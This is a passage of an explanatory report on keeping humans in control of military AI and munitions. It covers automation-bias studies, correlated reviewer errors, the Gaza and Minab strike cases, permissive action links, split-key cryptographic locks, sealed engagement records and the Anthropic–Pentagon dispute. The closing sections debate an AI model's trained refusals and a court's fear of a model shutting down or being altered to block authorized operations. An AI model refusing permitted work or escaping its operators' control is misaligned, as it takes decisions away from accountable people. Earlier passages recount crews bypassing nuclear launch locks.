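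People can also distrust machines too much, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even after seeing the algorithm do better. With weapons, this distrust causes wrongful refusals. A crew that has sat through many false alarms may ignore a real missile, so teaching operators only to doubt the machine could replace wrongful approvals with wrongful refusals.

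### What the experiments found

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, worked on the controls for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. She mapped how a controller takes in information and reaches a decision, to find which steps software could take over. Tests of a rough prototype revealed a potential for automation bias, and Cummings thought it equally important to have found steps that designers should not automate. In a separate experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, people used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, although their problem-solving strategies showed no statistically significant change. This is only indirect evidence that time pressure worsens automation bias, because people can use software more without trusting it too much.

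Cummings (2006) warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that an interface can put moral distance between people and their actions, so that they feel less responsible for a decision the software has laid out for them.

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national security context. Participants received advice from either a human or an AI, and the researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and leveled off among those who knew the most.

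If training moves people along this curve, a short introduction to AI could make a new operator less careful. But the study tested members of the public and did not randomly assign how much they knew about AI, so it doesn't show how a course would affect a soldier.

In two experiments published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a choice closer to a decision to kill. More than 500 participants in total controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures marked as friend or enemy, then one of the pictures without its mark, and had to decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random recommendation, and they could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

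The experiments probably overstate how often a trained crew would defer to a machine, because nobody's life was at stake and the pictures went by so fast that it made sense to seek another opinion. But they do show that people may abandon an answer they have already reached themselves.

Doctors are a useful comparison because they judge cases in their own profession. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half received unaltered advice, and the other half received advice in which the researchers had put errors in three of the six cases. Average accuracy was about 85 percent with the unaltered advice and 73 percent with the altered advice. The trial was small, but it isolates the harm that wrong advice does to people already trained to check it.

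### What a second person adds

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before the first nurse gives them. In 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues reported on 5,140 doses that observers watched nurses give at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses completed the check for more than nine in ten of them. But only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent, were independent. In the rest, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by reading out the expected dose.

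Where the hospital required a double check, carrying one out made no significant difference to errors (odds ratio 0.89, where 1 means no effect; 95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check without being required to (odds ratio 0.71). The nurses may have taken more care over checks they thought necessary, or careful nurses may have checked more often. Each check took more than six minutes on average. The study included too few truly independent checks to reveal much about them, but their scarcity shows how rarely people carry out a rule for independent checking as its designers intended.

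In a flight simulation that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000, an automated aid monitored the aircraft and sometimes failed. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the aid had not flagged, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted.

In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, Scott Sagan argued that extra guards can reduce security in several ways. People may take less care when they expect someone else to catch what they miss, and an organization that feels better protected may take more risks. Backups can also fail together from a common cause. Reduced care is a particular danger for a two-person rule, because each approver knows that the other is there.

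A friendly-fire incident over northern Iraq in April 1994 shows how this can happen without AI. The lead pilot of two US F-15s mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hind gunships and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two", which meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as confirmation that they were Hinds. The crew of a radar aircraft responsible for controlling the area did not stop the attack, and the F-15s shot down both helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Several people could have objected, but none of them made the check the others were relying on.

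### How correlated errors reduce the benefit

The earlier arithmetic for two approvers assumed that their errors were independent. Suppose instead that each wrongly approves a bad request with probability *p*, and that their errors have correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error says nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The chance that both err is then

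*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the probability that both approvers err if their errors are independent. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often the errors coincide than they would by chance. With *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.3, the result is 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 0.0031, which is some thirty times the probability for independent approvers.

| Correlation *r* | Chance that the second person errs if the first has | Wrongful releases per 10,000 wrongful requests |
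|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 11 |
| 0.3 | 31% | 31 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 60 |
| 1 | 100% | 100 |

If two approvers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the second person still usefully stops 69 of the 100 wrongful releases that one approver would allow, but a planner who assumed the errors were independent would expect 99.

Correlation also reduces the harm that a second approver does by refusing proper requests. If wrongful refusals are correlated to the same degree, the wrongful releases prevented and the wrongful refusals added are both multiplied by 1 − *r*, so at a correlation of 1 the second approver changes no decisions. The second person still takes as much time and needs as much pay and training, so the case for having one weakens as correlation rises.

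Both people may rely on the same AI-produced information, which is one way their judgments can become correlated. This shared reliance is more likely now that the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) attributes that figure to the Pentagon's AI chief.

### Review times in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an account of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The six Israeli intelligence officers the magazine interviewed said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man. Responsible Statecraft, drawing on this reporting, calls these reviews "a few seconds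 of rubber-stamping".

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said its systems were tools to help analysts, who had to verify independently that each target was lawful. The officers were anonymous and no outsider has published an audit of the review records, so the 20-second figure remains an allegation, but a serious one, because several people with direct experience gave specific and consistent accounts.

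At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could check 180 names in an hour. If 10 percent were wrong, that would include about 18 mistakes. Checking whether the target was a man would catch very few of them, since a civilian man who shared a militant's name would pass. The reviewers +972 described therefore had too little time and were also checking the wrong thing, so even ten minutes per name on the same check would not have helped much.

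### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), though other counts are higher. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images analyzed by Amnesty International and described in Air Force Times show that it was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. Just Security notes that the Guard's navy also used buildings on the same block, and that those buildings were lawful targets. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) identifies the basic problem as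 a military record that nobody had adequately updated when the site changed.

The evidence for American responsibility is strong. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) relays a New York Times report that a preliminary US military investigation found the United States responsible for a Tomahawk strike on the school. The investigation also pointed to outdated targeting data. Sources for a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also thought the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

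There is also good evidence that AI played a large part in the wider campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. This doesn't show that Maven proposed the school as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had, and the Pentagon has published no findings that settle the question.

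Unnamed sources give conflicting accounts of AI's part in the error. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists before a war, and the article suggests that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

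*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, cites a September Bloomberg report that an unreleased Pentagon review had found an overreliance on AI. The title overstates the finding, because by the newsletter's own account the review also listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts.

These accounts may be compatible. Analysts could have left an old entry on the list, and a faster process with fewer people could then have carried it through to a strike. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but it doesn't measure how long each review took, because planners can prepare targets long before a war and several people can review them at once.

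If people approved the strike, as American commanders say they always do, they relied on a record that was years out of date. A second officer reading the same record would have had no reason to object. A Reuters investigation found that the school had its own website and was active on social media, so someone who checked other sources might have objected.

### The September 2026 hearing

Minab was part of the background to a hearing that the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held on September 16. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

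In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions informed by AI. AI now does more to find and recommend targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. The concern therefore also applies to software that only gives advice.

Steven Feldstein, the Carnegie witness, made a similar argument to O'Connor in November. He called the time operators have to review a target "exceedingly small" and predicted that mistakes would follow. He added that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software combines so much of the intelligence.

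This is informed opinion, and none of it measures how often American reviewers approve a wrong target. The military may not have the records to find out. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when people pressed the Pentagon about strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI was involved. Without a record of what the software recommended, nobody can calculate how many of its errors the approvers caught.

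Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends less on whether a human or a machine decides than on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. This kind of error predates AI, but AI that copies existing practice can make it faster.

### Training, interface design and protected time

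Defenders of human approval can reply that most of these failures come from poor working conditions, which a military can change. Some experiments support this reply.

**Training.** In Skitka's flight simulation, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss problems the aid failed to flag. In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Elin Bahner and colleagues found that people whose training included rare failures of the aid checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. That supports the Army's decision to train Patriot crews on the incidents of 2003. But the physicians in Qazi's trial had also been trained in AI, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

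Long experience in the underlying job may help more. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated about 20 percent correctly, and even the most experienced group rated only about 45 percent correctly.

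In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as by asking for their own answer first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the advice did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so operators who can choose their own software may well reject them. Holbrook's participants also answered first and still deferred to the robot, so asking for an answer first is not enough by itself to prevent overreliance.

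Designers can also make it easier to notice contrary evidence. The US Navy studied this problem after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Navy researchers found that officers sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat throughout a scenario, regardless of new information. They built a prototype display to fit the way commanders make decisions.

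Campaigners want the law to protect the time an operator has to decide. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require that an operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch wants the speed and scale of these systems to stay within what their users can mentally handle. Both proposals are sensible for planned strikes, where an hour's delay often does little harm, but they are much harder to apply to a ship under missile attack.

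The evidence that more review time helps is also weaker than the evidence for training and design. More time helps only if the reviewer has something to check the recommendation against. A bipartisan House bill from July would address this more directly by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This should lower the correlation between the machine's errors and the reviewer's. The requirement might not have saved the school, because an old human-made record would count as a non-AI source. A rule that the second source must also be recent would have had a better chance.

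Somebody also has to set and enforce such standards. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a government audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

A military could test whether reviewers are paying attention in the same way that airports test baggage screeners. Airport screening software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A military could add known mistakes to a list of recommended targets, such as a hospital with an outdated label, and count how many the reviewers reject. It would also have to count the sound targets they reject, or it would reward people for refusing everything. The planted targets must never reach a live weapon, so these tests are safest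 in exercises and in planning software that has no connection to a launcher.

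## Could conventional munitions be locked until authorized, as nuclear weapons are?

Engineers could fit a conventional munition with an electronic lock that keeps it from arming until it receives a valid order, as a permissive action link (PAL) does in a nuclear weapon. The lock would make it much harder for a thief or an impatient crew to use the munition, but it would not stop an inattentive reviewer from approving a bad order. Locks would also be much harder to use on drones than on missiles in silos, because drones are more numerous and more exposed to jamming and capture.

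### How permissive action links developed

PALs began as a way to control American weapons stationed with allies. Around 1960, inspectors at a German airfield found a jet ready to take off with live nuclear weapons and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. President Kennedy ordered the installation of PALs in June 1962.

Many in the military opposed locks on nuclear weapons. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the computer security researcher Steven Bellovin (2004) writes that they resented the suggestion that they were untrustworthy and feared that locks would make the weapons less reliable. The generals accepted the locks because locked weapons could be placed closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

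An operator enters the code through a connector near the weapon's surface, but the switch it operates is deep inside, on a circuit the weapon needs to arm. Some early weapons had mechanical combination locks. Recent PALs take codes of 6 or 12 digits, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong ones, so even a short code is hard to guess. If a weapon allowed ten tries at a six-digit code, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it.

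A thief might instead try to wire around the lock. This was difficult but possible with early PALs, some of which carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. Designers later added a tamper-resistant skin, so that an attempt to break in ruins the weapon. The details are secret, and Bellovin, working from open literature, writes that he still knows nothing definite about how PALs work. He advises other lock designers to find the one path that every use must take and block it.

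Installing PALs took decades. In 1974, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none, and in 1981 half of the PALs in service were still mechanical combination locks.

### The eight zeros

A lock does not restrain people who already have the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that until 1977 the code to enable Minuteman missiles was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that when a House committee asked about this, the military denied that anyone had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

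Blair (2015) answered with official documents. A 1973 technical manual instructed crews to keep the code wheels at eight zeros "under normal conditions". The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch to enable the missiles but no step for entering a code. The first checklist to mention an unlock code dates from 1978. Between 1973 and 1978, according to the Air Force's declassified history, Strategic Air Command set out to remove "the launch enable code" from the launch centers and send it with the launch order instead.

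The documents strongly support Blair's main point that crews once had everything they needed to enable their missiles. They are less clear about the zeros. The wheels may have rested at zero while the panel supplied a different stored code, in which case the denial would be literally true but would not rebut his main point.

The Air Force made the change so that it could relax the two-person rule. It wanted to save money by having fewer crew members, which meant that those who remained would go on alert more often. To give them some relief, it decided to let one officer in a launch center sleep on duty. Keeping the code outside the launch center made up for the weaker two-person rule.

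Crews could also defeat the physical version of the rule, which relied on the distance between two keys. Bellovin (2025) writes in *When your security is too secure* that, from what he has read, launch officers worked out how one person could turn both keys by tying a string to a spoon fastened to one of them.

The easiest way around locks on conventional munitions would be a standing order that unlocks every munition everywhere for a year, which would leave the locks working but no longer restraining anyone.

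### A lock for a tank-hunting munition

A modern lock could use a digital signature. The signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one, so the munition doesn't have to contain a secret that could be used to sign new orders. According to Bellovin's 2004 account, engineers built a prototype PAL with public-key cryptography in the late 1980s, but the military never deployed it.

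For the tank-hunting munition from the earlier examples, the process could work like this:

1. At the factory, engineers store a public key in the munition and route its arming circuit through the lock.
2. A commander writes an order that names the munitions, area, target class and expiry time.
3. The holder of the private key signs the order.
4. The crew load it by cable before launch, or an officer sends it by radio during the flight.
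5. The munition checks the signature and then each line of the order.
6. If everything matches, the lock lets the munition arm once it is inside the area. It locks again when the munition leaves the area or the time runs out.

| Line in the order | Example | What the munition checks | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Serial numbers 401 to 420 | Its own number is on the list | Someone lists too many |
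| Area | A box ten kilometers on each side | Its position | An enemy fakes satellite navigation signals |
| Target class | Tanks | The label from its recognition software | The software mistakes a tractor for a tank |
| Expiry | Two hours after launch | Its clock | Someone sets the clock back |
| Order number | 7731 | It has not used this order before | Its memory loses the record |
| Signature | The commander's | The stored public key | Someone steals the private key |

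The signature and serial number are the most reliable checks because they don't depend on anything outside the munition. The target class is the least reliable, since a signature proves that someone with the key approved an attack on tanks, but not that the object on camera is a tank. Software that judges whether to allow an attack on a particular target is a separate control.

### Splitting the key among three people

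If one officer holds the private key, that officer can release the weapon alone. To prevent this, two people could each hold half of the code, as some older PAL combination locks allowed. But someone who knows half of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left to try instead of 10,000. And if either person dies, nobody can use the weapon.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir solved both problems in 1979 with a method based on the fact that two points determine a line. Suppose the secret is 11. A trusted officer picks a random slope, here 5, and uses the line 11 + 5*x*. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so 21 becomes 4. Each holder receives one point on the line.

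| Holder | *x* | 11 + 5*x* | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 21 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 26 | 9 |

The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0, and any two holders can find it:

- A and B see the value go from 16 to 4 in one step. The change is −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Stepping back from A's point gives 16 − 5 = 11.
- B and C see a change of 9 − 4 = 5. Two steps back from B's point give 4 − 10 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17.
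- A and C see a change of −7, or 10 modulo 17, over two steps. This is 5 per step, and 16 − 5 = 11.

A single holder learns nothing about the secret. Holder A knows that the line passes through 16 at *x* = 1, but for each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one slope fits. A real system would replace 17 with a prime number dozens of digits long, so guessing the secret would be hopeless.

Requiring approval from two of three holders also reduces both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. The table uses the earlier illustrative figures, in which each person approves 1 percent of wrongful requests and refuses 5 percent of proper ones. It assumes all three people consider every request and err independently.

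| Arrangement | Wrongful release | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Two of two | 0.0001 | 0.0975 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0073 |

Requiring approval from any two of three people prevents wrongful releases almost as well as requiring it from both of two, and it produces far fewer wrongful refusals than even a single approver. However, it needs a third trained person on duty, and the benefit shrinks if all three rely on the same faulty screen.

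When two holders combine their shares under Shamir's method, the computer they use has the whole key and could go on signing orders without them. Newer schemes, called threshold signatures, avoid this by having each holder produce part of a signature, so nobody ever assembles the key.

### Authorization before launch or in flight

The crew could load the tank hunter's order before launch, or an officer could send it once the camera has found a target.

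| | Before launch | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | A cable on the ground | A radio link near the time of attack |
| Effect of jamming | The attack can go ahead | The munition stays locked |
| What the approver knows | The latest reconnaissance | What the camera shows now |
| Changing one's mind | Needs a working link | The officer sends nothing |

Authorization before launch suits a known target that won't move, such as a bridge. Authorization in flight is better for moving vehicles, or for places where civilians may arrive after launch. In the earlier example of tanks that scattered, an approval became too loose after just over four minutes.

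A commander could combine the two by loading a short-lived order before launch and renewing it by radio. Renewing every four minutes during a two-hour flight would take 30 messages. If each message covered a group of 50 munitions, a force of 1,000 would need 600 messages. A computer could easily send that many, but a person considering each one would have to make a decision every 12 seconds. An officer would probably automate the renewals, so the messages would show only that the link was working.

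An abort command needs a signature too, or an enemy could call off every attack by broadcasting fake ones. But an enemy can still jam a genuine abort command, just as it can jam an authorization. A munition that requires renewed permission needs no abort command, because it stops its attack when the permission expires.

### When the link drops

Designers must decide in advance whether a weapon that loses its radio link stays locked, which lets an enemy disable it by jamming, or continues without human control. An order with an expiry time is a compromise because the munition can continue without contact, but only within limits someone has already approved.

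Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposes that a weapon should lose permissions immediately when the evidence behind them degrades but regain them slowly once the link or sensors recover. Otherwise, an enemy could control the weapon by switching a jammer on and off. If the jammer paused for two seconds in every 20, a munition that needed only one clean signal would regain full permission three times a minute, while one that needed 30 seconds of clean signals would never regain it.

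Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence it was based on. If the munition lost its target and found a similar one, or its software changed, the old permission would lapse. He would vary the recovery rule by weapon. A short-range defense against a mass attack, for example, would need a different rule from a munition loitering near civilians.

Oktenli raises the obvious objection that an enemy will jam continuously to create a safe zone. He replies that the weapon can still navigate, watch, keep track of a target or return, and that granting full authority on bad evidence "converts uncertainty into permission". This is a good answer for a reusable drone, but a weaker one for a loitering munition that exists only to attack and has a limited battery. If the munition circles over a tank until it runs out of power, the jamming has protected the tank.

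Staying locked isn't always safe either. If a locked munition runs out of power in flight, it will come down, and someone may pick up its live warhead. Designers would need to choose where it lands or crashes and ensure the fuze becomes permanently inert before then.

The anti-missile gun on a crewed warship avoids most of these problems. Its crew could unlock it with physical keys when they enter a dangerous area, and it wouldn't need a radio link to headquarters. But requiring a new authorization for each incoming missile would defeat the purpose of its automatic mode.

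### Keys for thousands of cheap munitions

The National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command supply the codes for enabling and launching the Minuteman, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. Supplying codes this way is practical for a few hundred missiles in fixed silos. Drone units would need codes for large stocks of munitions that move constantly, and some would sit in crates for years.

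Public keys make this easier because they aren't secret. The factory could install the same public root key in every munition, and the holder of the matching private key could give each commander a certificate valid for 30 days. The munition would check that the private root key had signed the certificate and that the commander's key had signed the order. If an enemy stole a commander's key, the key would stop working within 30 days. But if the enemy stole the private root key, the army would have to replace the public key in every munition.

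Sharing one secret code among all the munitions would be simpler and cheaper, but a single captured munition could then expose the code for all the others. A munition that has spent years without power won't have the correct time, so the crew must set its clock from a trusted source. Otherwise, someone could make an expired order valid again by turning the clock back.

A lock does much less to stop an enemy from using a captured conventional munition than a captured nuclear one. A nuclear explosion requires a precise sequence of events, so designers can arrange for tampering to ruin the weapon. Conventional explosive remains dangerous even after the electronics are destroyed, and an enemy can use it in another device. An enemy might also replace a drone's guidance computer and fly it again. The lock can still prevent easy use on the day of capture, which matters when a position changes hands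 with crates of munitions in it.

**Allies.** If the United States gives an ally locked munitions and keeps the only signing key, it can block any attack that uses them. If both countries must sign, as with the Thor missile, either can block an attack. Under a two-of-three scheme with a coalition headquarters as the third keyholder, neither country has a veto, because the headquarters and the other country can release the weapon together. Some governments may want this arrangement, while others may reject the scheme because of it. An ally that fears a sudden invasion might prefer worse munitions to ones that another government could leave locked.

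### Existing locks and timers

Governments have considered locks for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles because a single person can carry one and shoot down an airliner. The United States gave Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters in the 1980s and then spent years trying to buy back the unused ones. In 2003, the Group of Eight industrial countries agreed to examine whether new missiles could have launch controls that prevent unauthorized use. Guidelines from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, call for such features in newly designed missiles as the technology becomes available. The always/never problem arises here too, because the guidelines also say that these features should not make the missile less effective for its lawful user.

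Landmines can be controlled more simply, without a code, by making them destroy or deactivate themselves. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires at least 90 percent of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter to destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup that deactivates them, for example when a battery runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

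A mine that becomes inactive when its battery runs down is, in one respect, a better model for cheap munitions than the permissive action link (PAL). Nobody has to reach the mine to deactivate it, and jamming can't keep it active. A loitering munition could have a similar timer as a backup to its signed expiry. But the timer doesn't control who uses the mine or what sets it off while it is active.

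### A sealed record of who fired

A lock can prevent an unauthorized attack, but it doesn't show outsiders that a person authorized the attacks that took place. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written for a group of scholars who favor robot arms control, supports a treaty requiring a human decision for each use of force. Gubrud and Altmann accepted that inspectors could not realistically prove that a weapon's software had no autonomous mode, so they proposed that states instead keep a record of each engagement as evidence, sealed to prevent later changes.

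The operator and commander would each have a physical key, and the weapon would need both keys to operate, although one person could fill both roles. The control console would record what the operator saw, the commands, the identities stored in the keys and perhaps a video of the operator's hands. A "glass box", so called because anyone could inspect its design, would compute a hash of this record and store it with the time of the command. A hash is a short string that changes completely if someone alters even one bit of the record.

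The state would keep the full record secret, and inspectors would periodically collect only the hashes, from which they could learn nothing about the attack. If someone later alleged that a machine had acted alone, the state could produce the record and the inspectors could check it against the hash. A second glass box on the weapon would log the time of firing, because the operator's command can't have caused a shot fired before it.

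Gubrud and Altmann call this a conceptual sketch and concede that it is difficult to prove who gave a command. A hash shows that nobody changed the record after sealing it, but a state could stage the recording beforehand and still get a valid hash. The box on the weapon would suit a drone that returns to base much better than a loitering munition, which destroys the box when it hits its target. The scheme also depends on a live link, because the console's box sends its hash to the weapon's box right after the command. A munition that had lost contact couldn't supply this part of the evidence, even if it was obeying a lawful order loaded before launch.

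Even so, the records would be useful without a treaty. After the strike on the school in Minab, investigators could have used a sealed record to learn what each approver saw and when. It would have been evidence against the approvers as well as for them, so armed forces may resist keeping records they can't edit.

### Who should hold the keys?

A good key holder knows something the other holders don't, can respond in time and is accountable for the result. A drone unit's commander knows the local situation but is also the person the lock is meant to restrain. A higher headquarters has a wider picture, as the Patriot battalion had over Kuwait, but may be out of reach. For the tank hunter, a sensible set of three would be the unit's commander, the headquarters above it and a liaison officer who travels with the unit but reports to someone else. If the link to headquarters failed, the two people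 on the spot could still sign.

According to Bellovin's 2004 account, the Soviet military, the KGB and a political officer shared control of the country's nuclear weapons. The United States offered the Soviets PAL technology in 1971, but they declined because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". Rival organizations like these are less likely to make the same mistake or join the same plot, but an army could hardly attach personnel from two of them to every drone team.

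The supplier might also hold a key, or build its own limits into the product. In 2026 this possibility led to a court case between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024. The *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* describes how Anthropic restricts its models by training them to follow human values and intentions, adding safeguards that can detect and stop harmful activity in real time, and requiring users to accept a usage policy. The Pentagon's version had different safeguards from the civilian one.

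Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. He met Anthropic's chief executive on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days on March 6. ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that President Trump also tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude.

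The government argues that a commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will work, and that voters can hold a president responsible for a war but not a company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, objected in a statement to a supplier that joins military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that, after an early ruling in the government's favor in April, the acting attorney general said operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department.

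Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also argued that the government was punishing it for its views. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws and that courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found Claude was not a meaningful threat to national security. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

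The appeals court's majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. It also wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Lin, however, had found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access its model once the Pentagon has deployed it in a national security system. These points can both be true, because a company that can't access a deployed model still designs and trains the next version.

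On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

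Unlike the second key on the Thor missile, Anthropic's restriction did not require anyone at the company to approve an attack, and a contractual ban cannot physically prevent one. Claude's trained behavior and the real-time safeguards are closer to a lock, but they block whole categories of use and have no unlock code. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon had put Claude inside an autonomous weapon.

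The government has the better case against letting a supplier control individual attacks, because a company can't see the classified facts behind a strike, may be hard to reach in time and isn't part of the chain of command. Anthropic has the better case for stating before a sale what its product can't safely do, since it has tested the model more than its customers have and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. These positions are compatible. The harder dispute, which the courts have not settled, is whether the government may not only refuse to buy from the company but also label it a security risk.

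### The rule on suppliers

The presidential memorandum of June 5, which also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, is meant to prevent future supplier control. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on for their missions. It also bars material modifications without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but may grant exceptions of up to a year.

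Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, describes the rule as a ban on vendors "pulling the plug". The clearest case is a remote off switch held by a company, and the rule makes sense there, partly because hackers and foreign spies could also target the switch. The rule is less clear about a model trained to refuse certain tasks. If the government knew about and accepted the refusals when it bought the model, the supplier has not disabled anything, but one could still argue that it has the power to prevent a use.

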